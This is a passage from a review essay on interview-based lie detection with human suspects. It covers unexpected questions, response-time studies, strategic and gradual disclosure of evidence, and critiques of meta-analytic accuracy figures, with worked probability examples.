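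Real liars don't guess at random. If seven people in ten imagine the till near the door, two liars will both put it there about half the time. Separate copies of one language model might agree more often, since they would tend to make the same guesses. Two liars can also agree to describe a real lunch they had together on another day, which gives them a shared memory to draw on.

According to Bennett & Bennett, comparing answers to the spatial questions correctly classified 60% of truth-tellers and 80% of liars. Comparing drawings correctly classified 80% of truth-tellers and 75% of liars, a d′ of about 1.5, which is impressive for a method that needs only a pencil. But the spatial questions would implicate many honest pairs. If ten pairs in every hundred were lying, the questions would implicate 8 lying pairs and 36 honest ones, and the drawings would implicate 7 or 8 lying pairs and 18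 honest ones.

Bennett & Bennett say the questioner made these classifications. But Parkhouse and Ormerod list the experiment among those that analysed the answers after the interviews, so the figures measure how well the answers separated the groups. A detective judging during the interview might do worse.

*Detecting false intentions using unanticipated questions* (Bogaard, van der Mark and Meijer, 2019) describes a similar result from Sooniste and colleagues, who interviewed 232 people in groups of two or four about their plans. Liars were as consistent with the rest of their group as truth-tellers were on expected questions, but less consistent on unexpected ones.

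### Sorting objects while lying

A lone suspect can't contradict a partner, so the interviewer has to rely on the quality of his answers. Lancaster and colleagues, cited by Bogaard and colleagues, tested this with 80 people. Forty truth-tellers performed five tasks in a room. Forty liars looked into the room through a window and made up a story about performing five tasks themselves.

The interviewer asked four pairs of questions. The first question in each pair followed the way people normally recount events. The second covered the same theme from a different perspective in time or space, which made it harder to foresee. The interviewees had to sort objects while they talked, and their sorting speed measured how much mental capacity the interview left them.

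In three of the four pairs, liars' answers lost more detail than truth-tellers' when the interviewer moved to the unexpected question. Liars also sorted fewer objects per minute. The slower sorting is good evidence that lying took more effort, and it doesn't depend on anyone's opinion of how hard they were thinking. But it doesn't show that surprise caused the extra effort, because someone who finds the whole interview taxing will sort slowly throughout. For extra effort to explain the effect of the questions, liars' sorting would have to slow down more than truth-tellers' when an unexpected question arrived.

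The window suggests a simpler explanation. The liars had seen the room from one side and had never moved around in it. Answering a question that shifts the viewpoint may require details they never saw, and they could not supply those however much mental capacity they had to spare.

### Star signs and false names

The method suits false identities well because every personal detail implies others that an impostor may not have worked out. A woman who claims to have been born on 22 September should know that she is a Virgo. Monaro and colleagues used this idea in computer tests that tracked how people moved a mouse towards their answers. People with invented identities answered unexpected questions more slowly than truth-tellers and made more errors.

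Melis, Ursino and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting lies in investigative interviews through the analysis of response latencies*, tested the idea in spoken interviews with 60 Italian students. The 30 liars had five minutes to memorise a fictitious person's details, including a date of birth, an address and part of a tax code. After doing some sums, they had to recite the details correctly before continuing. The 30 truth-tellers filled in a form about themselves.

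Everyone then answered 36 questions in the same mixed order. Twelve were control questions that even liars answered honestly, such as what month it was. Twelve were expected questions about the memorised details, and twelve were unexpected questions about facts that followed from those details, such as a star sign. Melis and colleagues timed the gap before the first meaningful word and counted errors, including "I don't know".

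| Question | Seconds to answer, honest | Seconds to answer, lying | Errors out of 12, honest | Errors out of 12, lying |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Control | 0.82 | 1.21 | 0.03 | 0.03 |
| Expected | 0.77 | 1.36 | 0.07 | 0.60 |
| Unexpected | 1.72 | 5.90 | 0.87 | 4.67 |

The row for expected questions shows that after five minutes of study, liars gave false details almost as quickly as they gave true answers to the control questions, and the difference was not statistically significant. They were still slower than honest students, though Monaro and colleagues had found no significant difference between the groups on expected questions. Melis and colleagues cite earlier research in which well-prepared lies came faster than spontaneous ones. On the unexpected questions, where rehearsal did not help, the liars took more than three times as long as the honest students and got more than a third of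 the answers wrong.

Melis and colleagues gave the errors and response times to a logistic regression, a standard statistical method for sorting cases into two groups. It classified 98% of the students correctly. Its only error was labelling one honest student a liar.

### Why 98% is not an interviewer's accuracy

The program had advantages that detectives don't. It learned from students whose honesty Melis and colleagues already knew, then classified others from the same experiment. This procedure, cross-validation, guards against a rule that only memorises its examples, but it can't show that the rule would work with other questions, another interviewer or people other than students in their twenties. Each liar had also learned one of two identities a few minutes earlier, and had no reward for lying well.

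Those students lied about either every personal detail or none. Real suspects mix truth and lies, and Melis and colleagues point out that people with false identities often change only a few real details. The program's accuracy fell to 74% when it classified a single answer to an unexpected question. Its best accuracy was 83% when it compared each student's own answers across the three kinds of question, which allows for people who are slow in general.

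Still, some of this might carry over to real interviews. An interviewer can hear a six-second gap without software, and an officer holding a passport can check a star sign against the date of birth. But one experimenter ran all the interviews and scored some of the answers, and Melis and colleagues recommend that in future studies the experimenter not know who is lying. Jupe and colleagues had less success when they asked impostors about process instead of checkable facts. The amount of detail about places and perceptions in the answers was not a useful sign of lying.

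A real difference between liars and truth-tellers helps only if the listener notices it. Liu, Granhag and colleagues (2010), in *Can You Remember What Was in Your Pocket When You Were Stung*, found that children's willingness to answer an unexpected question was a cue to whether they were lying. But adults who watched children answer unexpected questions were no better at detecting the liars than adults who watched them answer expected ones.

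### The boxes on campus

Parkhouse and Ormerod tested what interviewers themselves could do. Sixty students planned a route across a university campus and collected coloured boxes from a distant building. Another 60 received the same instructions and map, and had five minutes to prepare a story that they had made the trip. Ten doctoral students, who did not know who was lying, each interviewed 12 of the 120.

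Every interview began with five general questions. The next five were either also general, about planning, or about space and time, such as where the boxes were in relation to the door. 111 visitors to a university open day read transcripts of the last five answers. The table shows the percentages that each group judged correctly.

| Last five questions | Interviewers: truths | Interviewers: lies | Interviewers: total | Readers: truths | Readers: lies | Readers: total |
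|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| General | 75 | 20 | 48 | 60 | 43 | 52 |
| Planning | 60 | 40 | 50 | 58 | 58 | 58 |
| Space and time | 75 | 55 | 65 | 67 | 70 | 68 |

Planning questions made the interviewers more suspicious of liars and truth-tellers alike, so they caught more lies but also wrongly accused more honest people, and their total accuracy barely changed. Questions about space and time helped them catch more liars without wrongly accusing more honest people, but their 65% accuracy was not significantly better than chance.

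Parkhouse and Ormerod conclude that the method's benefits seem limited to judgements made after the interview, but their figures don't firmly establish this. The interviewers' 65% and the readers' 68% are nearly the same, and one reason only the second is statistically significant is that it comes from 222 judgements instead of 40. The readers' result is also weaker than it looks, because those judgements covered only 20 transcripts of answers to five questions about space and time. One of those questions asked for the whole trip in reverse order, so the set didn't test surprise alone.

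The general questions may also have been a poor comparison. On a scale from 1 (completely expected) to 7 (completely unexpected), students rated them 4.1 on average, against 5.4 for the two unexpected kinds. If the questions meant to be predictable were already somewhat unexpected, the experiment probably understates the effect of a truly unexpected question.

Parkhouse and Ormerod's result on mental effort is their hardest to reconcile with the theory. They quote Vrij's 2014 account of the method, in which truth-tellers experience similar load whether or not they expect a question. In their experiment, though, truth-tellers and liars both found unexpected questions harder, by about the same amount. Melis and colleagues found a larger increase for liars, whose difficulty ratings rose by 1.3 on a five-point scale, compared with 0.7 for honest students.

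The difference may come from the questions. An impostor asked for a star sign must work out the right answer from a date of birth, while a liar who has to place some boxes beside a door can pick any spot. Inventing an answer this way may take little effort, even if the answer is wrong.

### When the honest have nothing to remember

Questions about planning have produced the least consistent results. Sooniste and colleagues found in 2013 that liars and truth-tellers described their intentions equally fully, but truth-tellers gave longer and more detailed answers about how they had planned them. *The Effect of Question Expectedness and Experience on Lying about Intentions* (2012) reports an experiment with 86 people about upcoming trips. The researchers assumed that travellers would expect general questions but not ones about transport, planning or the main event. According to Bogaard and colleagues'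 table of earlier findings, liars gave less detail than truth-tellers about transport, but not about planning or the main event, and more detail on the general questions.

In Bogaard and colleagues' experiment, half the participants planned to install presentation software on a university computer and make a presentation about their ideal excursion. The others planned to install a virus and used the presentation as a cover story. A confederate posing as an IT employee stopped them in the computer room and asked five questions about their intentions and five about their planning. Participants found the planning questions less expected and harder, as the theory requires. But in the 75 usable interviews, liars' answers to either kind of question showed no sign of being less detailed or less plausible, and if anything were slightly more detailed.

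The questions were both surprising and difficult, so neither quality can be enough. The honest participants had spent only ten minutes planning a presentation they had not yet made, and some said they found the topic unfamiliar. They had little more to remember than the liars did, much like the honest students who struggled to describe a library errand in reverse order. Bogaard and colleagues add that questions about space and time, the most successful kind in the campus experiment, would not help here, because nobody can recall the layout of an event that hasn't happened.

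A poorly chosen question can therefore harm honest people, because it makes them hesitate and an interviewer who believes in the method will read the hesitation as a sign of lying. Melis and colleagues concede that for some subjects there may be no suitable unexpected question.

Studies of professionals are more encouraging but harder to interpret. In Ormerod and Dando's research on airport security, liars gave shorter and less informative answers when screeners moved from predictable questions to unexpected ones, and detection improved. But unexpected questioning was one of six principles in the screeners' method, so the improvement can't be credited to it alone. Sooniste and colleagues trained experienced police officers in several techniques, including unexpected questioning, and the trained officers did better than untrained ones, though not significantly.

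### What an hour's notice would change

Suppose the detective gives each suspect the questions in writing, with an hour to prepare. Suspects could make notes, which would remove most of the strain on working memory. A liar on his own could draw a believable restaurant, check it against his story and look up his star sign. Two liars in separate rooms could each do the same, but unless they could talk during the hour, their drawings would differ because neither would know what the other had drawn.

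None of these experiments gave liars that hour, but the comparison suggests that the method works mainly because liars have prepared too little and, in pairs, have coordinated poorly. Working memory probably also matters in an ordinary interview, where liars have to answer within seconds. But the liars studied by Melis and colleagues may have spent some of the six seconds they needed working out facts that a more thorough liar would have learned beforehand.

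A lone liar can also avoid most of the difficulty by describing a real visit and changing only the date. The detective then needs other evidence of the date, such as a receipt or camera footage.

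## Holding back evidence until the suspect has given an account

Suppose the camera over the warehouse door recorded the thief coming out at 9:40 on Friday, when he claims he was at the cinema. The detective could show him the footage at the start and ask him to explain it. According to *Interrogating to detect deception and truth* (Hartwig, 2005), many police interrogations begin this way, and some police manuals recommend it. But the thief then knows what his story has to fit, so he can drop the cinema story and say he went to the warehouse to ask about a job. His statement now agrees with the evidence, as an honest man's would, and the detective has to go back to judging his voice and manner.

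If the detective doesn't reveal the footage and the thief says he was never near the warehouse, a prosecutor can show the court this statement-evidence inconsistency, which is hard to do with a hesitation.

Checking a statement against evidence is also closer to how people catch lies in ordinary life. *Deception detection* (Masip, 2017) describes research by Park and colleagues, who asked students to recall a lie they had uncovered and explain how they found out. The students mostly cited physical evidence, other people's reports, confessions or a clash with something they already knew, and they had often found out long after the lie. Masip and Herrero later got similar answers from police officers, though the same officers listed behavioural signs when asked how one can detect lies.

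### Planning, questioning and disclosing

Before the suspect arrives, the detective lists what each piece of evidence shows and how an innocent person might explain it. If footage shows a man leaving a warehouse at 9:40, he may work there, or may have been making a delivery or sheltering from the rain. A guilty suspect who sees the footage before giving his account can choose whichever explanation suits him. The detective therefore plans questions that will confirm or rule out each explanation while the suspect doesn't know why it matters.

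The detective begins by asking the thief for a free account of Friday evening, in his own words. The detective doesn't mention the warehouse, because once he has, the thief's failure to mention it means little.

The interviewer then asks specific questions. In Hartwig's example, a witness has seen the suspect's car near a crime scene. Without revealing what the witness saw, the interviewer asks whether the suspect has a car, what it looks like, whether he used it that day and where he drove it. The detective can likewise ask the thief whether he has ever worked at a warehouse, whether he made any deliveries on Friday and where he was when it rained. If the thief says no to the first two and "in the cinema" to the third, he has ruled out his best excuses. An innocent man who sheltered in the doorway has a chance to say so before anyone accuses him.

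Only then does the detective disclose the evidence, either all at once (late disclosure) or in steps (gradual disclosure). Li, Granhag and colleagues (2026), in *Using large language model based AI suspects*, describe a tool for doing it in steps, the Evidence Framing Matrix. It varies how strong the source of a piece of evidence sounds and how specific the claim is. For the warehouse it might look like this:

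| | Vague claim | Specific claim |
|---|---|---|
| Weak source | "We have information that you were in the docks on Friday." | "We have information that you were at the copper warehouse on Friday." |
| Strong source | "A camera recorded you in the docks on Friday." | "A camera recorded you leaving the copper warehouse at 9:40 on Friday." |

The detective starts with the vague claim from a weak source and works toward the specific claim from a strong one. At each step, the thief can stick to his story and contradict the evidence, or change it and contradict himself, which researchers call a within-statement inconsistency. Liars tend to stick to their stories, so they contradict the evidence more often than they contradict themselves. An innocent man who has already mentioned the doorway has nothing to revise, so the detective has little reason to lead him through the steps.

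### Why the guilty deny what the innocent volunteer

Any true detail might help convict the thief, but in the free account he can leave the warehouse out. Hartwig calls this avoidance, a term from research on how people and animals respond to threats. A direct question makes avoidance harder, because the thief must then either admit something incriminating or deny something that the detective may be able to prove. The guilty suspects in Hartwig's experiments tended to deny, which she calls an escape response. She proposed this explanation after seeing the results, and says it needs testing.

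Innocent suspects usually see no risk in telling their story. After one of her experiments, Hartwig asked 82 mock suspects how they had tried to appear truthful. About 61% of the liars had planned a strategy before the interview, compared with 38% of the truth-tellers. The truth-tellers' most common approach during the interview was to tell what had happened. Among the truth-tellers, 83% expected the interviewer to believe them, compared with 51% of the liars, and many truth-tellers said this was because their innocence showed.

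Hartwig connects this confidence, which is often misplaced, to a common belief that people get what they deserve. Among the truth-tellers who faced untrained interviewers, 81% expected to be believed, but 57% were. The method depends on their openness, which gives the interviewer something to compare the liars with. But it also leads them to admit having been at the scene, which a less careful interviewer may take as a sign of guilt.

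### Three hours of training

Hartwig first tested the timing of disclosure by itself. Half of 64 students stole money from a briefcase in a shop. The other half visited the same shop on an errand that made them touch the briefcase, so the same evidence (witnesses and fingerprints) applied to everyone. The experimenters revealed this evidence either at the start of the interview or at the end, and 128 other students judged the recordings.

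When the evidence came first, liars contradicted it as rarely as truth-tellers did, and observers judged about 42% of the suspects correctly. When the evidence came last, liars omitted and denied more of the incriminating facts, and accuracy rose to about 61%. Observers in this second group recognised 68% of the lies but only 54% of the truths. Hartwig suggests that they treated a contradiction as a sign of lying but didn't treat agreement as a sign of honesty. The 42% is worse than chance, and unaided judges usually get about 54% right, so the improvement over the usual rate is about seven points.

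In her next experiment, published with colleagues in 2006, 82 police trainees each questioned one mock suspect about a similar theft, using a short case file. Half had first taken about three hours of training. They learned to pick out the incriminating facts in a file, plan questions about them, ask first for a free account and withhold the evidence until the end, and they practised on each other. The training did not cover general signs of lying. The other trainees interviewed however they liked. The table gives the share of suspects each group judged correctly, with d′ calculated from those figures.

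| Trainees | Truths | Lies | Total | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 57% | 55% | 56% | 0.3 |
| Trained | 85% | 86% | 85% | 2.1 |

Liars contradicted the evidence more when a trained interviewer questioned them, while truth-tellers were equally consistent with trained and untrained interviewers. Trained interviewers were also more likely to call a suspect a liar the more he contradicted the evidence, but this relationship was not significant among untrained interviewers. The untrained interviewers' result fits an experiment by Bond and colleagues, described by Masip, in which people sometimes ignored perfectly reliable information about the situation and judged by behaviour instead.

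Liars seldom realised how badly they were doing. Of those whom trained interviewers questioned, 42% thought they had convinced the interviewer and 14% had.

This is a large effect from a short course. Brennen and Magnussen warn that judges who see many statements learn what is typical of that set, which inflates their accuracy. Hartwig's study avoids this problem because each trainee judged only one person, much as a detective does. But each group had only 41 trainees, so the trained interviewers' true accuracy could plausibly be anywhere from about 72% to 93%. The suspects were also students, the case was simple, and every piece of evidence was accurate.

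The experiment also can't show how much each part of the training contributed, because the trained interviewers withheld evidence, asked better questions and knew which cue to look for. The earlier experiment suggests that changing only the timing of the evidence helps less. Experience doesn't seem to be a substitute for training. Hartwig also let 30 criminal investigators, with an average of nearly 22 years in the police, interview as they pleased, and they judged 57% of their suspects correctly.

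### When to disclose

Hartwig, Granhag and Luke pooled the experiments on timing in 2014. Masip reports that the difference between liars' and truth-tellers' inconsistencies was substantially larger when interviewers used evidence strategically than when they disclosed it early. *A meta-analytic review of the timing for disclosing evidence when interviewing suspects* (Oleszkiewicz and Watson, 2021) updated that analysis and added experiments on gradual disclosure. Guilty suspects contradicted the evidence more than innocent ones did, and they contradicted it more when interviewers disclosed it late or gradually rather than early.

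Oleszkiewicz and Watson also found signs of small-study effects, meaning that small experiments reported larger effects than big ones. This often happens when small experiments with disappointing results go unpublished. Oleszkiewicz and Watson therefore advise considerable caution about the size of some effects. The direction of the effects is better supported, and Brennen and Magnussen, who are sceptical of most verbal methods, call a free account followed by late and gradual disclosure the best general advice now available to practitioners. *Disclosing Evidence in Investigative Interviews*, a review for trainers, also warns that confronting people early with too much evidence, to pressure them into agreeing with it, often produces unreliable statements.

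These meta-analyses measure contradictions, but an interviewer can draw out contradictions without being good at telling who is lying. An experiment by Li and colleagues illustrates this. They recruited 78 Chinese adults as interviewers and 78 as suspects in a mock case about a backpack of explosives at a railway station. The honest suspects had lost their backpack there, and the liars had planted it. The interviewers had three pieces of evidence and up to ten minutes on a video call.

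A third of the interviewers received no training. Another third read and watched instructions on the method, and the rest also practised on two chatbots that Li and colleagues had told to play guilty suspects. Each group interviewed 13 liars and 13 truth-tellers.

| Interviewers | Contradictions per liar | Contradictions per truth-teller | Truths recognised | Lies recognised | Total accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
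| Untrained | 1.5 | 0.4 | 3 of 13 | 9 of 13 | 46% |
| Instructions | 4.5 | 0.8 | 6 of 13 | 10 of 13 | 62% |
| Instructions and practice | 4.5 | 0.2 | 13 of 13 | 10 of 13 | 88% |

The gap in contradictions between liars and truth-tellers was 0.63 standard deviations with untrained interviewers, which is not statistically significant, 1.24 with interviewers who had instructions, and 1.74 with those who had instructions and practice. Interviewers who only had instructions drew as many contradictions from liars as those who also practised, but they still misjudged more than half of the honest suspects. Almost all of the improvement from training came from accusing fewer honest people, as the number of liars caught hardly changed.

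The reason for that improvement is unclear. The improvement was not significantly related to how often the interviewers used the matrix or how much weight they said they gave to contradictions. The difference between the two trained groups was also not quite statistically significant. Only the trained groups had to pass a comprehension test to take part, so they may have been more able or more careful to begin with.

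The count of contradictions may also be inflated. An interviewer who presents the same fact in three ways gives a liar three chances to deny it, so some of the rise from 1.5 to 4.5 may come from the extra challenges.

### Ten facts, three of them known

A small calculation shows the liar's disadvantage. Suppose ten facts would incriminate the thief, such as being at the warehouse and buying bolt cutters on Thursday. The detective can prove three of them, but the thief doesn't know which. He denies four at random and doesn't dispute the rest.

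He avoids contradiction only if all four denials fall among the seven facts that the detective can't prove. There are C(10,4) = 210 ways to choose four facts from ten, and C(7,4) = 35 ways to choose four from those seven. The chance of at least one contradiction is therefore

1 − C(7,4)/C(10,4) = 1 − 35/210 = 5/6, or about 83%.

Now suppose he has noticed the camera over the door and admits he was at the warehouse. He chooses his four denials from the other nine facts, two of which the detective can prove. The table shows how his risk falls as he correctly guesses more of the evidence.

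| Pieces of evidence guessed | Facts he chooses from | Chance of at least one contradiction |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 1 − 35/210 = 83% |
| 1 | 9 | 1 − 35/126 = 72% |
| 2 | 8 | 1 − 35/70 = 50% |
| 3 | 7 | 1 − 35/35 = 0% |

The suspect's first correct guess lowers the risk by 11 percentage points, and his last lowers it by 50. So a liar who knows most of the evidence still faces considerable risk, and a detective who accidentally reveals one piece hasn't lost much.

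None of these numbers depends on how much the thief can hold in mind. He could write down all ten facts, mark the four he means to deny and keep the list in front of him, and the chance of contradicting the evidence would still be 5/6. A better memory would stop him contradicting himself, and might help him invent an excuse once the detective reveals the footage, but he still wouldn't know what evidence the detective has. He can reduce that disadvantage only by finding out or working out what the evidence is.

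The suspect may infer some of the evidence, for example by remembering a neighbour at a window or reasoning that a shop keeps records of card payments. The detective's questions can also give it away. If he asks about only the three facts he can prove, a perceptive suspect may admit exactly those three. Asking about all ten facts in the same tone would hide which ones he can prove.

Limited working memory may still play a part, because drawing such inferences while telling a story takes effort. In the 2006 experiment, liars reported more mental effort than truth-tellers when the interviewers were trained, but not when they were untrained. The training therefore made the interview harder mainly for the guilty, as researchers had hoped reverse-order recall would. Here, though, the effort probably comes from not knowing which denials are safe.

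Real suspects choose which facts to deny. A sensible thief lowers his risk by admitting whatever the police could easily check. But the facts he most wants to deny, such as being inside the warehouse, are often the ones detectives have worked hardest to prove.

### Honest contradictions

Honest people also contradict evidence, because they forget. Suppose an innocent man has a one in ten chance of misremembering each of the three facts that the detective can check. His chance of getting at least one wrong is 1 − 0.9³, or about 27%. The guilty man in the example is about three times as likely to contradict at least one fact, so a contradiction is useful evidence but far from proof. If the detective requires two contradictions, the innocent man's risk of coming under suspicion this way falls to about 3%, but the detective catches the guilty man only one time in three.

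Vague answers are a greater danger. Li and colleagues counted replies such as "I can't remember exactly" as contradictions, along with outright denials, which they could justify because they knew who was lying. They cite Oleszkiewicz and colleagues, who warn that in practice, treating an omission as a contradiction can strengthen an interviewer's presumption of guilt. A detective who did so might count an innocent suspect's poor memory against him several times in one interview.

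A suspect who contradicts the evidence may also be lying about something other than the crime. A man who spent Friday evening with a lover near the warehouse may deny being in the area for reasons unrelated to the copper. The footage shows that his statement is false, but the detective still has to find out why he made it. And if a witness misread a number plate, an honest suspect's true account will contradict the evidence.

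### When the method doesn't apply

The interviewer needs some evidence to withhold, and in many cases there is none at the time of the interview. Nahari and colleagues' verifiability approach is a partial substitute. The interviewer asks for details that the police could check, such as card payments or the names of companions, because liars are expected to avoid them. In one study that Masip describes, truth-tellers gave more checkable details when asked for them, but liars did not. Brennen and Magnussen report that a meta-analysis of 28 comparisons found a moderate difference between truth-tellers and liars in the expected direction. They add that most of the studies were too small, and that the idea's originators co-authored many of those with the largest effects.

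The law may also prevent interviewers from holding evidence back. Sandham (2020), in *Improving professional observers' veracity judgments*, points out that where the police must disclose evidence before an interview, as in the UK, guilty people have plenty of opportunity to prepare and practise a story. In the ten-facts example, full disclosure puts the thief in the last row of the table.

Knowing the tactic helps a suspect less than knowing the evidence. A thief who has read about strategic disclosure will realise that a friendly question about his Thursday shopping may be a trap, but he won't know whether the detective has the receipt. He can protect himself by denying less, though each fact he admits limits the story he can tell. He can also refuse to answer. Li and colleagues did not let their mock suspects stay silent or say "no comment", because no interview technique works on a suspect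 who won't answer.

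## How much accuracy the methods add

In experiments so far, judges were right between about 40% and nearly 90% of the time. Luck explains some of that spread. Someone who judges 20 statements by guessing at random will often score as low as 40% or as high as 60%, while someone who guesses on 200 will rarely score outside 43% to 57%. Pooling many studies reduces the effect of luck, but it doesn't correct a flaw that the studies share.

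The best-known pooled estimate comes from *A cognitive approach to lie detection* (Vrij, Fisher and Blank, 2017), which combined studies of three techniques: imposing cognitive load, asking unexpected questions, and encouraging interviewees to say more. Fourteen of the studies compared such an interview directly with a standard one. The table gives the average accuracy, with d′ calculated from the figures for truths and lies.

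| Interview | Truths | Lies | Total | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 57% | 47% | 56% | 0.10 |
| Cognitive approach | 67% | 67% | 71% | 0.88 |

The strategic use of evidence is separate from the three techniques. Vrij, Granhag and colleagues (2022), in *Verbal Lie Detection*, treat it as an interview protocol with its own rationale, so these averages do not include the 85% accuracy that Hartwig's trained interviewers achieved by withholding evidence.

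The 71% total can be higher than the accuracy for both truths and lies because the averages may come from different studies. In any one study, total accuracy has to fall between the two. But suppose one experiment reports 67% for truths, lies and the total, and another reports only a total of 75%. The average for truths and for lies is then 67%, and the average total is 71%. If this is what happened, the studies that gave only a total found higher accuracy than the ones that gave a breakdown. The standard interviews have a smaller gap of the same kind, since the midpoint of 57% and 47% is 52% but the total is 56%.

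The d′ is z(0.67) − z(0.33) = 0.44 + 0.44 = 0.88 for the cognitive approach and z(0.47) − z(0.43) = −0.08 + 0.18 = 0.10 for standard interviews. These values are only illustrative, since no single judge produced the percentages. An unbiased judge with the same total accuracy rates would have a d′ of 1.1 for the cognitive approach and 0.3 for standard interviews, so the improvement is about 0.8 either way. If 50 of 100 interviewees were lying, judges using the cognitive approach would catch about ten more liars and wrongly accuse about five fewer honest people than judges using standard interviews.

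### Judges and classifiers

Levine, Blair and Carpenter (2018), in *A critical look at meta-analytic evidence for the cognitive approach*, re-analysed the same data and concluded that the advantage was much smaller than Vrij and colleagues had claimed. They objected, first, that the averages mixed two kinds of accuracy. In some studies, people judged who was lying. In others, researchers coded features of the interviews, such as the amount of detail, and used a statistical procedure to measure how well those features separated liars from truth-tellers. According to Parkhouse and Ormerod, when Levine and colleagues separated the two kinds, accuracy was 78% for the statistical classifications and 62% for human judges. The original 71% is close to the midpoint of these figures, so it is a poor estimate of either.

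Like the program that sorted Melis and colleagues' students, a classifier has help that a detective doesn't, and it may even be scored on the same statements that set its cut-off. Brennen and Magnussen describe the same problem with Criterion-Based Content Analysis, a checklist experts use to look for signs of real experience in a statement. They put its apparent accuracy at around 70%. The best guess is that 12 points of this come from confusing how well statistics can separate true statements from false ones with how well people can, which would leave 58%.

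Levine and colleagues' second objection was that accuracy in the control conditions was unusually low, which makes any technique look good by comparison. In the experiment with the missing £10, for example, the officers who watched ordinary interviews were right only 46% of the time. The pooled control figure of 56% is slightly above the 54% that unaided people usually manage, but 54% is the wrong comparison if about half of the results come from classifiers. *Lie Detection from Multiple Cues* (Hartwig and Bond, 2014) pooled 144 samples in which statistical procedures classified statements from several cues at once, and accuracy was about 68%. An even mixture of people at 54% and classifiers at 68% would score 61%. Compared with that, the cognitive approach adds about 10 points instead of 15. This is a rough estimate, because the mixture in the control conditions may not have been even.

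The third objection was that the most supportive findings came from the least reliable data. An accuracy rate based on a few judgements can be far above or below the true value, and researchers are more likely to notice and publish the high ones.

The originators replied in *A re-analysis that supports our main results* (2017), which was published online before the critique appeared in a journal issue. They argued that Levine and colleagues had also concluded that the approach produces a modest improvement, and they rejected all three objections. They wrote that they had averaged two sets of results on statistical grounds, and that this is not a confound in the statistical sense. They argued that whether the controls were aberrant depends on the benchmark and on the type of test and meta-analysis. They added that the claimed relationship between unreliable data and high accuracy was not statistically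 significant even in Levine and colleagues' own analysis (p = 0.16).

The first objection still holds in substance, whatever the right word for the problem is. The 62% figure, about eight points above the rate for unaided people, is the better guide to how well a detective would do. On the controls, the reply is right that the size of the gain depends on the benchmark, but the most suitable benchmarks make it smaller. The third objection is the weakest. If unreliable data had no connection with high accuracy, chance would still produce, about one time in six, a relationship at least as strong as the one Levine and colleagues found. With so few studies, though, their test could easily have missed a real relationship.

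Both sides now use words like "modest" or "smaller", which fit 62% better than 71%. Vrij and colleagues had concluded from the 71% figure that practitioners may find the approach useful in their daily work.

### Observers who know what to look for

In *Does the cognitive approach to lie detection improve the accuracy of human observers?*, Mac Giolla and Luke (2020) avoided the mixture by measuring only how accurately people detected lies. In their main results below, the interval beside each estimate gives the range of true averages reasonably compatible with the data.

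| Estimate | Accuracy | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| All observers | 60.00% | 56.42% to 63.53% |
| All observers, corrected for publication bias | 55.03% | 48.83% to 61.16% |
| Naive observers | 52.37% | 48.80% to 55.93% |
| Informed observers | 75.81% | 71.52% to 79.86% |

Publication bias arises when studies with positive results are more likely to be published. If ten laboratories test a useless technique and only the three with the luckiest results publish, the average of the published studies will make the technique look effective. Statistical corrections estimate what the average would be with the missing studies included. Here the correction lowers the estimate by about five points and leaves an interval that includes 50%, so by this estimate the approach may not help the average observer at all.

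Informed observers have been told which cues to look for, perhaps that liars leave out details of place and time, while naive observers have only an ordinary sense of what lying sounds like. The naive observers' accuracy was slightly below the usual 54%, although the interval includes that figure. Changing the interview apparently doesn't help observers who don't know what the change should reveal. For unbiased judges, these accuracies correspond to a d′ of about 0.1 for naive observers and 1.4 for informed ones.

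That is encouraging because the theory behind the approach predicts it. Ordinary cues are too faint to help much, even for someone who knows them, so detecting lies takes both stronger cues and someone who notices them. Bogaard, Fieweger and Meijer (2026), in *I Told You So! Verbal cue beliefs are associated with truth detection*, tested the effect of knowledge alone. They asked 246 people to list the cues they thought gave liars away, and then to judge true and false autobiographical statements. People with more accurate beliefs about verbal cues found the true statements slightly more credible, but they were no more suspicious of the false ones. Whether they read, heard or watched the statements made little difference.

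Knowing the cues helps a little, and a special interview without that knowledge helps hardly at all, but the two together seem to bring accuracy to 76%. This comparison draws on studies that used different lies and different judges, so an experiment that varied both factors with the same interviews would be a stronger test.

*How researchers can make verbal lie detection more attractive for practitioners* identifies the cues that Mac Giolla and Luke's informed observers used. Some come from Cognitive Credibility Assessment, a later name for the three techniques that Vrij and colleagues pooled. Others come from Assessment Criteria Indicative of Deception (ACID), which combines the cognitive interview with yes-or-no questions meant to disrupt a liar's strategy. The article lists the strategic use of evidence as a separate method with its own meta-analysis, so that method does not seem to be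 part of the 76% either.

In one study of ACID, experienced US police officers took eight hours of training in how to interpret the details of a statement. Their accuracy rose from barely above chance to about 90%. But Brennen and Magnussen point out that much of the research on ACID comes from a single laboratory, and that nobody knows how long the effect lasts or whether it carries over from recordings to live interviews.

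### What weakens the 76%

Studies of informed observers probably make up a minority of the evidence. If the overall 60% is a simple weighted average of 52% for naive observers and 76% for informed ones, the informed studies account for about a third of the weight. Publication bias may affect them too. Mac Giolla and Luke's corrected figure covers all observers together, so we can't tell from it how far the informed figure alone would fall.

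They also found considerable heterogeneity, meaning that the studies' results differed by more than chance would explain. The interval of roughly 72% to 80% describes the average of all such studies, and the next study could fall well outside it. A police force that adopted one of the techniques would have its own questions, cues and suspects, so its accuracy could be well below the average even if it did nothing wrong.

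Informed observers may also get better instructions than a real interviewer could expect. If researchers find out which cues separate liars from truth-tellers in a set of interviews, then teach observers those cues for judging the same interviews, the observers have been given part of the answer. A detective has to choose cues before knowing whether they work on his suspect.

Brennen and Magnussen's warning about judges who see many statements may apply here too. They propose training people and then collecting one judgement from each, or re-analysing the existing experiments with only each person's first judgement. They expect accuracy might be lower when measured this way.

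The largest gap in the research is on countermeasures. Mac Giolla and Luke note a lack of studies on what happens when suspects know the method and try to beat it. In the response-time experiments, such attempts almost eliminated the effect of lying. ACID looks vulnerable too, because a reasonably sophisticated suspect could learn which criteria it uses.

Some cues should be easier to fake than others. Vrij, Granhag and colleagues describe an experiment in which truth-tellers and liars went on the same mission, and the liars had to lie only about why. The interviewer asked only what they had done, so the liars could have described everything truthfully, but they still reported fewer details. A suspect who learns that observers treat a sparse account as a sign of lying could add detail, at least about the parts of the story that are true. That would be harder for a liar who has never seen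 the inside of the cinema he describes.

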